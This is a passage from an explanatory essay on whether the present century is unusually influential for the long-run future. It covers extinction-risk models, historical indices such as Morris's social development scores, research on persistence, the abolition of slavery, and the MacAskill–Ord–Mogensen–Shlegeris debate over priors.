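The simple model gives every century the same value, v, but later centuries may contain more people with better lives. Suppose the second century is worth 2v, the third 3v, and so on. If the risk is 10% in every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains v instead of 0.1v. The gain is 19v if value grows with the square of time, and 541v if it grows with the cube, as in Tarsney's model of space settlement. High risk still greatly reduces the value of the future, but fast enough growth can make this century very important even if no safer period follows. Thorstad doubts that growth will be so fast, partly because demographers expect the world's population to shrink.

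If the value of each century grows, importance can also keep rising while the risk stays the same. Suppose the first century is worth v, each later century is worth v more than the one before, and the risk is 10% per century. Cutting a single century's risk by a tenth, to 9%, gains v in the first century, 1.9v in the tenth and 10.9v in the hundredth. But humanity has only about a one in 34,000 chance of reaching the hundredth century.

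This growth would not prevent the drop at the end of a time of perils. If value grows by v each century in the earlier example of ten dangerous centuries followed by safety, the gain falls from about 10,090v in the tenth century to 101v in the eleventh. It then rises by only 0.1v per century, so it would take about ten million years to return to its peak.

The model also assumes that people can change only their own century's risk. If they could cut a constant risk of 10% per century by a tenth in every century, they would gain about 1.1v instead of 0.1v. Thorstad doubts that an institution founded today could keep reducing risk for millions of years. A treaty might do so for several centuries, but even removing all risk for ten centuries would gain only 10v if the risk then returned to its old level.

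Extinction is the only catastrophe in the model. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* describes Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden's challenge to the assumption that the population would eventually recover from any smaller disaster. If they are right, preventing a war that would kill 99% of people could also greatly affect the long-run future, and a measure based only on extinction would not capture that effect.

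Finally, the calculations assume that people in every century can cut their risk by the same fraction, although some eras can do much more than others. In 1600, nearly all the risk of extinction probably came from natural dangers. Suppose this risk was one in 10,000 per century and the ten dangerous centuries of the earlier example began in 1900. Cutting the risk by a tenth in 1600 would then have gained only about 0.004v, roughly a thousandth of the 3.9v available in the first dangerous century. People in 1600 could not have gained even that much, because they had almost no way to reduce natural dangers. Reducing extinction risk has therefore almost certainly become more important since then, whatever happened to other kinds of influence.

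## What the historical record shows

All the historical evidence on this question is indirect, because nobody can observe how much the long-run future depended on the decisions of 500 BCE or 1500 CE. Historians and economists have estimated what past societies could do, listed major turning points, and traced present differences between places to decisions made centuries ago. Some of this evidence has biases that could create the appearance of a trend.

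### Morris's index of social development

To explain why Western countries came to dominate the world, the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris scored societies from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE on their ability to master their surroundings and "get things done" (*Social Development*, 2010). He defines the West as the societies that grew out of early farming near the headwaters of the Euphrates and Tigris, and the East as those that began between the Yellow and Yangzi rivers. At each date he scores only the most developed part of each. For the West, this was Egypt in 3000 BCE, the central Mediterranean in 100 CE and the United States in 2000 CE.

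The index adds up four scores. Energy capture is the energy each person uses per day, in food, fuel and everything else. Organisation is measured by the size of the largest city, because huge cities take a great deal of organisation to run. War-making capacity covers armies and weapons. Information technology covers how many people can read, write and calculate, and the tools they have for storing and sending information.

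In *The Measure of Civilization*, Morris (2013) gives 250 points in each category to the region that led in 2000 and scores everything else in proportion. In his example, which uses cities, Tokyo's 26.7 million people in 2000 are worth 250 points, so each point stands for 106,800 people. London's 6.6 million people in 1900 therefore give the West 61.8 points.

| Year | West, total | East, total | West, war-making only |
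|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 BCE | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| 1300 BCE | 24.2 | 17.8 | 0.03 |
| 1000 BCE | 22.3 | 18.9 | 0.03 |
| 100 CE | 43.3 | 33.4 | 0.12 |
| 700 | 28.5 | 38.9 | 0.04 |
| 1200 | 31.3 | 42.7 | 0.08 |
| 1400 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 0.11 |
| 1700 | 41.0 | 45.3 | 0.35 |
| 1800 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 0.50 |
| 1900 | 170.2 | 71.1 | 5 |
| 2000 | 906.4 | 564.8 | 250 |

The Western score took about 14,000 years to rise tenfold, then rose eighteenfold in the two centuries after 1800. But it also fell for long periods. It dropped by a third between 100 and 700 CE, as the western Roman Empire collapsed, and did not return to its Roman level until the eighteenth century. During that decline, the largest Western city shrank from about a million people to about 125,000. The Eastern score fell by 15% between 1200 and 1400.

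Morris finds the same five forces in every great collapse: mass migration, epidemics, state failure, famine after long-distance trade breaks down, and climate change. Several of these can do enormous damage without anyone choosing to cause it.

In an interview about *whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, Morris described an upward trend interrupted by collapses, which have become larger while recoveries have become faster. His scores do not clearly support the claim of faster recoveries. The West needed about 300 years to regain its earlier peak after the low point of 1000 BCE, but about a thousand years after the low point of 700 CE.

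Morris accepts that his scores are bound to be wrong, but he thinks the error is probably below 10% and definitely below 20%. If his score for Rome is 10% too high and his score for the year 700 is 10% too low, the West still declined by about a fifth. If both errors are 20%, the decline almost disappears. The smaller Eastern decline after 1200 would disappear with errors of only 10%. Errors of this size could not remove the rise since 1800.

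### Capability and importance

The importance of an era's decisions may not follow a curve like Morris's, because his index measures what a society can do, and the long-run future may depend very little on how that society uses its abilities. Muhammad founded Islam in Arabia, outside the regions that Morris scored, in the early seventh century, when the Western score was lower than it had been for about 900 years. Nearly two billion people now follow the religion. If the founding of the world religions was a particularly influential moment, as MacAskill suggests it may have been, importance can peak when capability is at a low point.

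The shape of the curve also depends on how much weight each category gets. Morris weights them equally because he sees no reason to prefer one. In 1800, energy capture supplied 82% of the Western total and war-making only 1%. Someone interested in the power to destroy civilisation would look at war-making alone. That score rose about fourfold between 100 and 1800, then another 500-fold by 2000. Even this rise may not be proportional to importance, which depends on whether people can cause a catastrophe that nobody recovers from; doubling the number of muskets in 1700, for example, would not have brought them any closer to causing one.

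Morris doubts that individual decisions matter much on the largest scale. He was surprised by how rarely the actions of famous people mattered 500 years later. He thinks China would have been in much the same position by 1600 or 1700 without the Mongol invasions, and that if Britain had not industrialised just before 1800, some other country would almost certainly have done so within about a century. In his view, people are free to make strange choices, but societies whose choices suit their circumstances flourish and the others disappear. If he is right, capability could rise enormously without any one person's decisions becoming more important.

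Morris also argues that importance has risen, based less on capability than on how closely the world is connected. When hunter-gatherers outgrew their food supply after the last Ice Age, some societies began farming and most did not. He guesses that perhaps 10% succeeded, and their descendants then took over most of the world. The failures made little difference in the long run because so many societies were trying. He argues that humanity, which now has nuclear weapons, is running a single global experiment instead of many separate ones.

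Suppose that 50 separate societies each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, and that one success is enough for all of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.5%. If a reformer doubles one society's chance to 20%, the overall chance rises by less than 0.06 percentage points. If there is only one global society, the same reform raises the overall chance by 10 points, which makes it more than 170 times as important.

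This argument is persuasive for problems that threaten everyone at once. It is less persuasive for inventions, because in a connected world every country can copy the first success. It also implies that the importance of each era's decisions rose mostly over roughly the past 500 years, as the world became connected, rather than steadily since the Stone Age.

Some researchers judge historical change by whether people could undo it. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) use Morris's war-making scores to show how extreme the industrial revolution was, but they treat "practically irreversible change" as the core of any transformation. Such a change has long-lasting effects, would be impossible or extremely damaging to reverse, and creates or destroys something that has no equivalent. Electricity qualifies because removing it now would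 probably kill huge numbers of people.

Irreversibility is a better guide to importance than capability, but it is not enough. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also mention the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s, although civilisation would hardly be different with another layout. Farming had vast and lasting effects, but no person or council decided that humanity should adopt it. To measure the importance of decisions, one would have to find changes that lasted, had large effects and could have gone otherwise.

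### Do turning points come faster and faster?

If great turning points are coming closer together, each century's decisions may matter more than those of the century before. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a 2006 paper by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, describes such a pattern. Schmidhuber counts back from 2040 in 80-year lifetimes. Modern humans began spreading out of Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256, farming at 128 and writing at 64. The distance keeps halving, through ancient Greece at 32 and Chinese printing at 16, down to the first commercial computers at one lifetime and the World Wide Web at a half. If the pattern continued, the intervals would shrink to nothing in about 2040.

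The fit is looser than it sounds. The entry at eight lifetimes falls in 1400, and Schmidhuber allows an error of not much more than 10%, or about 64 years. But the entry includes both the Mongol Empire, which was largest in the late thirteenth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517. There are so many famous events that it would be easy to find one for every date.

Schmidhuber himself raises a more serious doubt. He suggests that individuals and societies may give the same amount of memory to each period, even though the periods double in length the further back they go. A historian in 1525 could have looked back at Western printing in about 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that, and predicted by the same reasoning that history would converge in about 1540. Schmidhuber also warns that he may be biased, because he was born in 1963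 and would very much like to see the convergence.

This effect could be strong enough to make a constant rate of important events look like acceleration. Suppose that the rate has never changed, and that an event's chance of appearing on a list is inversely proportional to its age. The period from 20,480 to 40,960 years ago is 256 times as long as the period from 80 to 160 years ago, but each event in it is 256 times less likely to make the list. Both periods will therefore supply the same number of entries, and the turning points on the list will get closer together toward the present.

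The physicist Theodore Modis has studied such lists for more than twenty years. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 128 milestones from earlier lists, from scientists and from ChatGPT, and grouped them into 14 main ones, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to AI in 2023. He defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all 14 are equally important, which gives

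complexity added = constant / years until the next milestone

*Homo sapiens* emerged about 433,000 years after the previous milestone, fire, while AI came only 28 years after the internet. According to the formula, the internet therefore added about 15,000 times as much complexity as fire. Modis fits a bell-shaped curve to the results and concludes that complexity is peaking about now. He expects the next milestone in about 2050 and progressively longer gaps after that. Schmidhuber saw the intervals shrinking to nothing in almost the same decades, so lists of this kind support opposite forecasts.

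In a 2012 book chapter, Modis himself had written that people's greater awareness of recent events would be enough to explain the whole exponential pattern. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether people a thousand years from now would know what Facebook was.

Modis now gives two reasons to think the problem is limited. First, if one selects only a handful of the most important events, people are likely to remember them however old they are. Second, his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone has forgotten an event of that rank from so short a period.

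These replies do not address how Modis groups events. He sorted the 128 milestones into time bins that get longer further back in time, then turned each cluster into a single milestone. One of the resulting 14 combines the wheel, writing, bronze, the Giza pyramid, Hammurabi's laws and the Olmec civilisation of Mexico, which are spread over about two thousand years. Four others fall within the past 130 years or so. This method would produce shrinking intervals even if historians knew the past perfectly.

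Morris measured every date by the same standard, and his scores leave no doubt that recent change is faster than ancient change. The milestone lists add little to that evidence, and they don't show whether decisions have become more important. Modis assumes that every milestone is equally important in his sense of the word, and neither he nor Schmidhuber asks which milestones depended on anyone's decisions.

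### Tracing present differences to old decisions

Economists study more directly whether the effects of old decisions last by finding places that a past event affected differently and checking whether those places still differ today. Machielsen's lecture slides, *Spatial Correlation*, list typical findings that connect Roman roads to modern economic activity and historical plough use to present attitudes about gender.

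One of the best-known examples is the *mita*, a forced labour system in colonial Peru and Bolivia. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish required more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared districts just inside the system's boundary with districts just outside it, where the land and people had been similar before the *mita* began. Households inside now consume about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher. Dell found that these districts historically had fewer of the large landowners who secured property rights and pressed for roads elsewhere.

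Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth studied an even longer interval in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012). When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people blamed the Jews, and some towns massacred their Jewish residents. Among the more than 300 towns compared, those that had carried out massacres were about six times as likely to see attacks on Jews in the 1920s, and the Nazi Party won a larger share of the vote there in 1928. The connection was weaker in towns with a tradition of long-distance trade, which suggests that contact with outsiders can weaken an old hatred.

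Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) found a similar legacy of the slave trades in a survey covering 17 African countries. People from ethnic groups that lost more members to slavery are less likely to trust their neighbours, their relatives and their local governments.

Together, these studies suggest that a decision can affect ordinary lives for centuries. However, the economic historian Morgan Kelly has questioned much of this research. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), he analysed 27 studies from leading journals and replaced their historical variables with spatial noise, random values that are similar in neighbouring places. In most of the studies, the noise often explained the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical variable often still appeared to explain it.

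The problem is that neighbouring places resemble each other. Suppose rainfall and church attendance both happen to decline from north to south. A study of 100 districts would find a strong connection between them even if neither affects the other. Researchers judge such connections by the t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, and usually take values above about 2 seriously. If the study reports a t statistic of 5, but neighbours are so similar that the 100 districts carry only as much information as ten independent ones, the true figure is about 5/√10, or 1.6.

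Of the 25 studies in Kelly's slides for a talk, *Understanding persistence* (2020), 14 reported a t statistic above 3.3, which chance alone should produce about once in a thousand tries. Six reported a value above 5.1, which should happen about once in ten million. Kelly suspects that the values are so high because the researchers had far less independent evidence than they thought, though they could also mean that history affects the present extraordinarily strongly.

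In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly tests twenty studies by checking whether the historical variable in each outperforms artificial noise with the same spatial pattern. His tests show that noise could have produced many of the results, but they don't show that it did. Studies that compare close neighbours, such as Dell's, are less exposed to broad geographic trends than studies that compare whole countries. Kelly also proposed a way for researchers to defend their findings.

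More recent work has focused on better methods. Conley and Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2024; published in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025) introduced a new regression procedure and two tests, one that replaces the historical event with noise and one that uses artificial outcomes. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues, 2025) proposed using other outcomes from the same places to estimate how strongly the places resemble each other. If two counties have similar wages, crime and school results, for example, a researcher should not count them as two fully independent pieces of evidence.

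Even the studies that survive these tests provide little evidence about the very long run. Two centuries after the *mita* ended, the gap in consumption is about 25%. If it halved every 200 years, it would be about 0.02% after another 2,000 years. A difference still measurable after several lifetimes may be negligible over the timescales longtermists care about.

The method also misses the decisions that could matter most, those that affect everyone equally, because it compares places that an event affected with places that it did not. If a medieval decision had made the whole world 10% richer, comparing districts would not reveal it. Unaffected places are harder to find for modern decisions, since news, goods and weapons now reach almost every country.

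### Would slavery have ended anyway?

A decision with lasting effects is not necessarily important. If other people would soon have brought about the same result, the decision only changed when it happened. The abolition of slavery is a good test case because it transformed law and morality almost everywhere, and historians still disagree about whether it was inevitable.

Slavery existed in most large civilisations for thousands of years, with few organised attempts to end it. In the eighteenth century, Quakers such as Benjamin Lay persuaded other Quakers in Pennsylvania to reject it. In 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to campaign against the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade within the British Empire in 1807 and passed a law abolishing slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Britain then spent decades using its navy and diplomats to stop other countries'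 slave ships.

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. In his account, the American Revolution created an unusual opportunity to organise by making Britons anxious about their country's moral reputation. On this view, disapproval could have continued for generations without producing a movement. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was far from inevitable.

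Events in the French Empire also suggest that abolition was not inevitable. France abolished slavery in 1794, after enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, revolted. Napoleon restored it in 1802, and it lasted in France's remaining colonies until 1848. The moral advance of 1794 was not yet secure, since a single ruler could reverse it. The revolt also shows that abolition did not depend only on campaigners in London.

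The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that Britain turned against the slave system once its Caribbean colonies were in decline and industrial interests no longer needed them. If he was right, the campaigners succeeded because economic change had already removed the main obstacle.

Later research has weakened that argument. Seymour Drescher showed in *Econocide* (1977) that the British slave colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for about sixty years. In the American South, slavery was highly profitable until the Civil War, so falling profits do not explain why it ended.

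A broader economic argument is harder to refute. Industrial societies need educated workers who can change jobs, so countries that kept slavery might eventually have fallen behind and either reformed or lost power. Morris thinks poor solutions usually disappear this way. Supporters could point to Russia, which freed its serfs in 1861 without a mass campaign like Britain's, and to Cuba and Brazil, which ended slavery in the 1880s. But Nazi Germany forced millions of people to work in modern factories, and the Soviet Union ran mines and construction projects with prisoners, so industry does not make forced labour impossible.

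The number of countries that abolished slavery is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the abolitions were not independent. Britain pressed Brazil to end its slave trade, and reformers in different countries read about one another's victories. As with Kelly's neighbouring districts, dozens of abolitions may provide little more evidence than one. Historians also cannot observe what would have happened if the London committee had never met.

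The importance of the campaign against slavery depends heavily on what would have happened without it. If slavery would have ended everywhere sixty years later anyway, the campaigners spared millions of people terrible suffering but probably had little effect on the distant future. But if there was a 5% chance that slavery would otherwise have survived until its defenders could make it permanent, and such a future would be worth half as much as a free one, then the campaign was worth 2.5% of the future's value, and few decisions since could have mattered as much.

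The evidence against Williams's argument shows that the campaigners mattered for at least a generation or two. It does not settle whether slavery could have lasted for many centuries. Anyone who says that decisions in the 1780s were much less important than today's has to assume that slavery could not have lasted that long.

### Whether the record shows a trend

Evidence about persistence is biased against recent decisions. A law from 1950 cannot yet have lasted a century, however important it turns out to be. Lasting effects are also easier to find than vanished ones, because researchers usually start with a difference that exists today and look for its origin.

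Suppose that people made 1,000 major decisions in the year 1000 and another 1,000 in 1900. Both groups are equally durable, and in each century half of the decisions that still have effects stop having them. By 2026, about one decision from the year 1000 and about 420 from 1900 still have effects. A historian who looked for the longest-lasting decisions would choose the one from the year 1000 and might wrongly conclude that people's choices mattered more in the Middle Ages.

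Milestone lists favor recent eras because people remember recent events in more detail. Counting turning points can therefore make importance appear to rise, while studying persistence can make it appear to fall. A fairer comparison would follow all the major decisions of each era for the same number of years, including the failed laws and forgotten sects, but the necessary records do not exist for most of history.

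The burials at Sungir, northeast of Moscow, show how much is missing from the historical record. In the interview, Morris said that people there buried their dead in about 32,000 BCE with thousands of hand-drilled beads and with mammoth tusks that they had spent hundreds of hours straightening. Children received the same treatment, which in a later society would suggest a ruling family. Then the burials stopped. Archaeologists cannot find out whether Sungir's leaders made decisions that changed who survived the Ice Age, or made none that mattered outside the local area.

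The historical evidence supports a large rise in what societies can do, especially since 1800, and in the number of people a single disaster could affect. Those changes are good reason to think that preventing global catastrophes has become more important. For decisions about religion, values and institutions, the evidence is compatible with importance rising, falling or peaking occasionally, and some of the most likely peaks came when societies could do very little by modern standards.

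## How likely it is, before the evidence, that our time is special

MacAskill has another argument that hardly depends on history. He asks how likely it is, before we look at any evidence about our own time, that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. Philosophers call this starting probability a prior.

### Reasoning as a random person

The self-sampling assumption is the rule that, before other evidence, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who ever live. If n people ever live and m of them have some property, your prior for having it is m/n. Mogensen explains the rule with the example of a party with 20 guests, four of whom the host secretly admires. A guest who knows only this should think there is a 20% chance of being one of the four, and a 5% chance of being the guest the host admires most.

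The rule is hard to dispute for ordinary comparisons. About 5.4 million people live in Scotland, so a Scot who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should give themselves a one in 54,000 chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people. MacAskill applies the same rule to influence. He tests a version of the hinge claim in which we are among the very most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live, and he suggests taking "very most influential" to mean the top million.

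If people settled 0.1% of the galaxy's stars, with as many people around each as MacAskill assumes for the Earth, there would be a trillion trillion people still to come. The prior chance of being among the million most influential would then be

10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18

or one in a million trillion. That is about as likely as dealing a royal flush from a well-shuffled pack three times in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would be one in 100 million, similar to winning a lottery.

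These figures are for individuals. About 8 billion people are alive now, so even if they included the million most influential people ever, a random living person would have a one in 8,000 chance of being one of the million. The prior chance that the most influential person ever is alive today is therefore 8,000 times higher than the chance that you are in the top million, but it is still only about one in 125 trillion if a trillion trillion people are yet to come.

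### Fishy conclusions

A low prior is not always a reason for disbelief. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about one in 10^68, yet when you deal a jumbled order, you rightly believe what you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds and so on, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them.

MacAskill calls the second result "fishy". Both orders are equally unlikely in a shuffled pack, but the perfect one has another explanation that is not wildly improbable. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that nobody shuffled the pack, and that an unshuffled pack comes out in perfect order half the time. The chance of getting perfect order from an unshuffled pack is then one in 2,000, which is overwhelmingly higher than the chance of getting it by shuffling. No similar explanation makes one jumbled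 order more likely than another.

MacAskill thinks that if we seem to be among the most influential people ever, the most likely explanation is that we are reasoning badly. One common error is salience bias, which he illustrates with Li Si's remark to the ruler of Qin about "the one moment in ten thousand ages". Li Si warned that if the ruler hesitated, the rival lords would recover and form an alliance that not even someone with the virtues of the Yellow Emperor, a legendary sage king, could conquer. Qin united China in 221 BCE, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. Li Si may have been right that the opportunity was rare, but he could not have compared it with ten thousand ages. He also had a reason to exaggerate, because he wanted his ruler to go to war.

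MacAskill suspects that he and Parfit had a similar motive. Both wanted the world to do much more to prevent extinction, so they may have been too ready to accept arguments that the danger is high. He also notes that people have often overestimated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles, though he admits these are anecdotes and would like to see a proper study.

However, a grand claim about one's own time is not always a sign of bias. John Adams, later the second US president, said that the institutions Americans were then creating would last for thousands of years, and that if they began wrongly they could recover only by accident. MacAskill quotes him as a possible example of someone who understood how influential his time was. Adams sounds as confident as Li Si, so we can't tell from a claim's confidence whether it is right.

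### How much evidence it would take

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable some evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this factor gives the new odds. A probability of one in 100 million corresponds to odds of about 1 to 100 million, and a probability of one in ten to odds of 1 to 9. To get from the first to the second, one needs a Bayes factor of

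(1/9) / (1/100,000,000) ≈ 11 million

MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for a time of perils or an approaching lock-in are informal, and few outside critics had examined them closely when he wrote. He doubts that they deserve much more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

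Comparing the evidence with a single trial makes the gap look harder to close than it is, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would have a combined factor of about 14 million. If the prior is one in a million trillion, it would take 36 such trials. But the arguments that we live at the hinge of history are far from independent, since Parfit, Bostrom and Ord rely on many of the same facts and have read one another's work.

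MacAskill tried to estimate the actual Bayes factor in his 2019 post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* People who witnessed the rise of Christianity or Islam, the Reformation or the world wars could all have had good reason to think theirs was the most influential time. If people in even one of the past hundred centuries had strong but misleading evidence of this kind, the chance of seeing such evidence at an ordinary time is about 1%. The Bayes factor is then at most 100, which would raise a probability of one in 100 million only to one in a million.

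### When the future might be short

MacAskill assumes in his figures that a vast number of people will live after us, which is why Mogensen objected that he had changed the subject. If we knew that the hinge claim was true in MacAskill's sense, we would also know that humanity would survive for a very long time, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent.

A natural fix that Mogensen considers is to assume only that the expected number of future people is astronomical. Someone who thinks humanity may soon die out can accept this, because even a small chance of an enormous population makes the expected number enormous. But under this weaker assumption, the prior probability that our time is special is much higher.

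Suppose a party will have either 10 guests or 1,000, with equal probability. The expected number is 505, so it is tempting to put your chance of being the most admired guest at one in 505, or about 0.2%. The correct method is to work out your chance in each case and then take the average:

(0.5 × 1/10) + (0.5 × 1/1,000) ≈ 5%

In general, if N is the number of people, the prior is the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N. The two can differ greatly when small and large values of N are both reasonably likely.

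Now let N be the number of people alive now or in the future, in millions, so that 1/N is the chance of being among the million most influential of them. Mogensen supposes that there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. That possibility alone contributes

0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 0.000013

or about one in 77,000. This is some 13 trillion times higher than one in a million trillion, a difference of thirteen orders of magnitude.

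Given Mogensen's correction, the huge number of people who might live is not enough reason to reject Parfit's claim. But nearly all of the increase in the prior comes from the possibility that nobody follows us, in which case the million most influential people from now on are bound to be among those alive today. If a trillion trillion people do follow, the prior is still one in a million trillion, so the correction does not make it any more likely that we have great influence over a long future.

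MacAskill also considers a weaker claim, that we are among the most influential people of the next thousand years. This may be all a donor needs to know, since money might not last longer than that. If each of the next ten centuries is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a 10% chance, so believing the claim would not require a Bayes factor in the millions. MacAskill still considers it unlikely, because it is hard to show that we have more influence than people a few centuries from now.

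### Ord's prior for early people

In the comments on MacAskill's post, Ord wrote that he disagreed most with the prior, which he thought the argument mainly depended on. Some events, such as humanity dying out or someone locking in its values, can happen only once and leave no later century able to be the decisive one. Later centuries are therefore less likely to be decisive. If such an event has a 10% chance of happening in each century, provided it hasn't happened already, the chance that it happens in the first century is 10%, but the chance that it happens in the tenth is only 3.9%.

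Nobody knows the chance of a decisive event in a given century, so Ord suggests starting from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule. If an event has not happened in n periods, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). A new machine that has run for eight days without breaking down would have a 10% chance of breaking down on the ninth. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so if no decisive event has happened yet, the chance of one in the next century is one in 2,002. Ord slightly prefers a variant, 1/(2n + 2), which gives one in 4,002.

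He would also rather count lifetimes than centuries. He estimates that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as about a twentieth of human history so far. This raises the prior to about 5%, or 2.5% on his preferred variant, and he thinks the available evidence can easily raise the probability above 10%.

MacAskill replied that he and Ord were assigning priors to different things. Ord's rule concerns whether a decisive event will happen, whereas MacAskill wants to know who the most influential person is, and the rule gives impossible answers to that question. Suppose exactly three people will ever live. The first would have a 1/2 chance of being the most influential, the second 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, and the third 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. These add up to only 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. By the same rule,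 the first person who ever lived should have been 50% confident of being the strongest person ever, even if they knew that billions would follow.

The answer also depends on when we start counting. The chance of a decisive event in the next century is more than one in five if we count from the start of the Industrial Revolution, less than three centuries ago, but roughly one in two million if we count from the first mammals. MacAskill worried that the rule would give the same chance to a lock-in of fascist values as to a lock-in of any values at all, although the second must be more likely.

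Ord answered that he would not use the rule for strength, or for any other quality when the total population is known. He would use it when the population is very uncertain or when one event prevents later ones. For different kinds of lock-in, he would first ask how long each would take to have an even chance of happening. He also accepted as a weakness that the simplest version of his rule gave only a one in 2,001 chance of getting through 2,000 centuries without a decisive event.

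Ord's main point was more modest. He argued that if early times deserve more weight than later ones, MacAskill can't show from the prior alone that the evidence that we live at the hinge of history is far too weak. MacAskill agreed that early people deserve more weight but thought Ord's version was too extreme. Another participant averaged over several simple curves, some rising, some falling and some with a single peak. After allowing for causes coming before effects, this person put the chance that the most influential time was in the past at over 50%, and the chance that it falls in the next ten centuries at 2%.

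These starting points require vastly different amounts of evidence. The table lists them all as priors for the hinge claim, although some are about individuals and others about centuries.

| Starting point | Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 | Probability after a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, with a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in a million trillion | 110,000 trillion | 1 in ten thousand trillion |
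| MacAskill, with a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 11 million | 1 in a million |
| Mogensen, with a 10% chance that we are the last generation | 1 in 77,000 | 8,600 | 1 in 770 |
| A 10% chance that Ord's prior is right, and otherwise almost zero | 0.5% | 22 | 33% |
| Ord | 5% | 2.1 | 84% |

Someone who thinks Ord's prior is probably wrong, but gives it a 10% chance of being right, needs only modest evidence to take the hinge claim seriously. MacAskill's argument therefore works only if we are nearly certain that priors like Ord's are wrong.

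### Shlegeris on being early

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2020), in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history*, argued that we should be surprised by how early we live rather than by how influential we are. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in ten trillion. Roughly a tenth of those 100 billion are alive now, so being in the most influential generation would be only about ten times less likely. Yet ordinary evidence, such as fossils and population estimates, is enough to convince us that we live early.

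Once we accept that we are early, the prior for the hinge claim is no longer tiny. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the most influential generation is among the first 100 billion people. If about a tenth of those people are alive now, and each is equally likely to belong to that generation, the chance that it is ours is about 2%. Shlegeris thinks it quite plausible that early times matter most. For example, a volcanic eruption could have wiped out a small early population, whereas no single disaster could kill everyone once people had spread across distant galaxies.

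In his view, MacAskill's reasoning mostly gives us reason to doubt that we are early. Perhaps few people will come after us, or perhaps we live in a computer simulation of the past run by people in a much later age. MacAskill had raised the simulation possibility in his 2019 post, reasoning that our descendants would probably study the most influential time in history more than any other, so people who seem to be living in it are especially likely to be simulated. He was reluctant to put much weight on this argument and left it out of his paper.

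Shlegeris also objected that the original post implied an absurdly low risk of extinction. MacAskill had assumed a 0.01% chance that civilisation lasts for a trillion years. If this century is typical, that assumption requires an extinction risk of only about one in a billion per century. Shlegeris thinks it more reasonable to start from the visible dangers and conclude that humanity probably won't last that long. But MacAskill had already reworded the argument in March 2020, and Shlegeris accepts that his objection does not apply to the new wording.

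In reply, MacAskill conceded that anyone who accepts his prior must still accept one of several surprising conclusions. Either extinction risk is almost zero, humanity will almost certainly not have a long future, today's risks are harder to prevent than later ones, later people will have other opportunities just as large, or most value does not lie in the future. He thought the evidence should move us away from this prior, but thinking about the prior had made him more sceptical of high estimates of risk. He no longer believed that the existential risk from nuclear war this century was as high as 0.1%.

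Shlegeris's last objection is that the argument for waiting also implies that we are special. If money can grow 17,000-fold in two centuries, people who live early can do far more good by investing than almost anyone who comes after them. Living that early would be as remarkable a coincidence as living at the hinge of history. MacAskill does not contradict himself, because his measure leaves out the good done by investing, but anyone who distrusts claims that we are special should also distrust the claim that we can do unusual good by investing.

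### Whether order in time changes the starting point

We know roughly where we come in the sequence of human lives, and this greatly changes how likely we are to have some properties. Suppose the 20 guests arrive at the party one at a time, and you arrive first. Your chance of being the funniest guest is still one in 20, but your chance of having chosen the music is much higher, because nothing was playing when you arrived. Influence over the future is more like choosing the music, in that coming early makes it more likely.

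This is consistent with the self-sampling assumption, which tells us what to believe before we know when we live. Once we take our position in time into account, the answer depends on how influence varies with position, which is what people disagree about. It doesn't matter whether we build our earliness into the prior, as Ord does, or treat it as evidence, as MacAskill prefers, as long as we count it only once.

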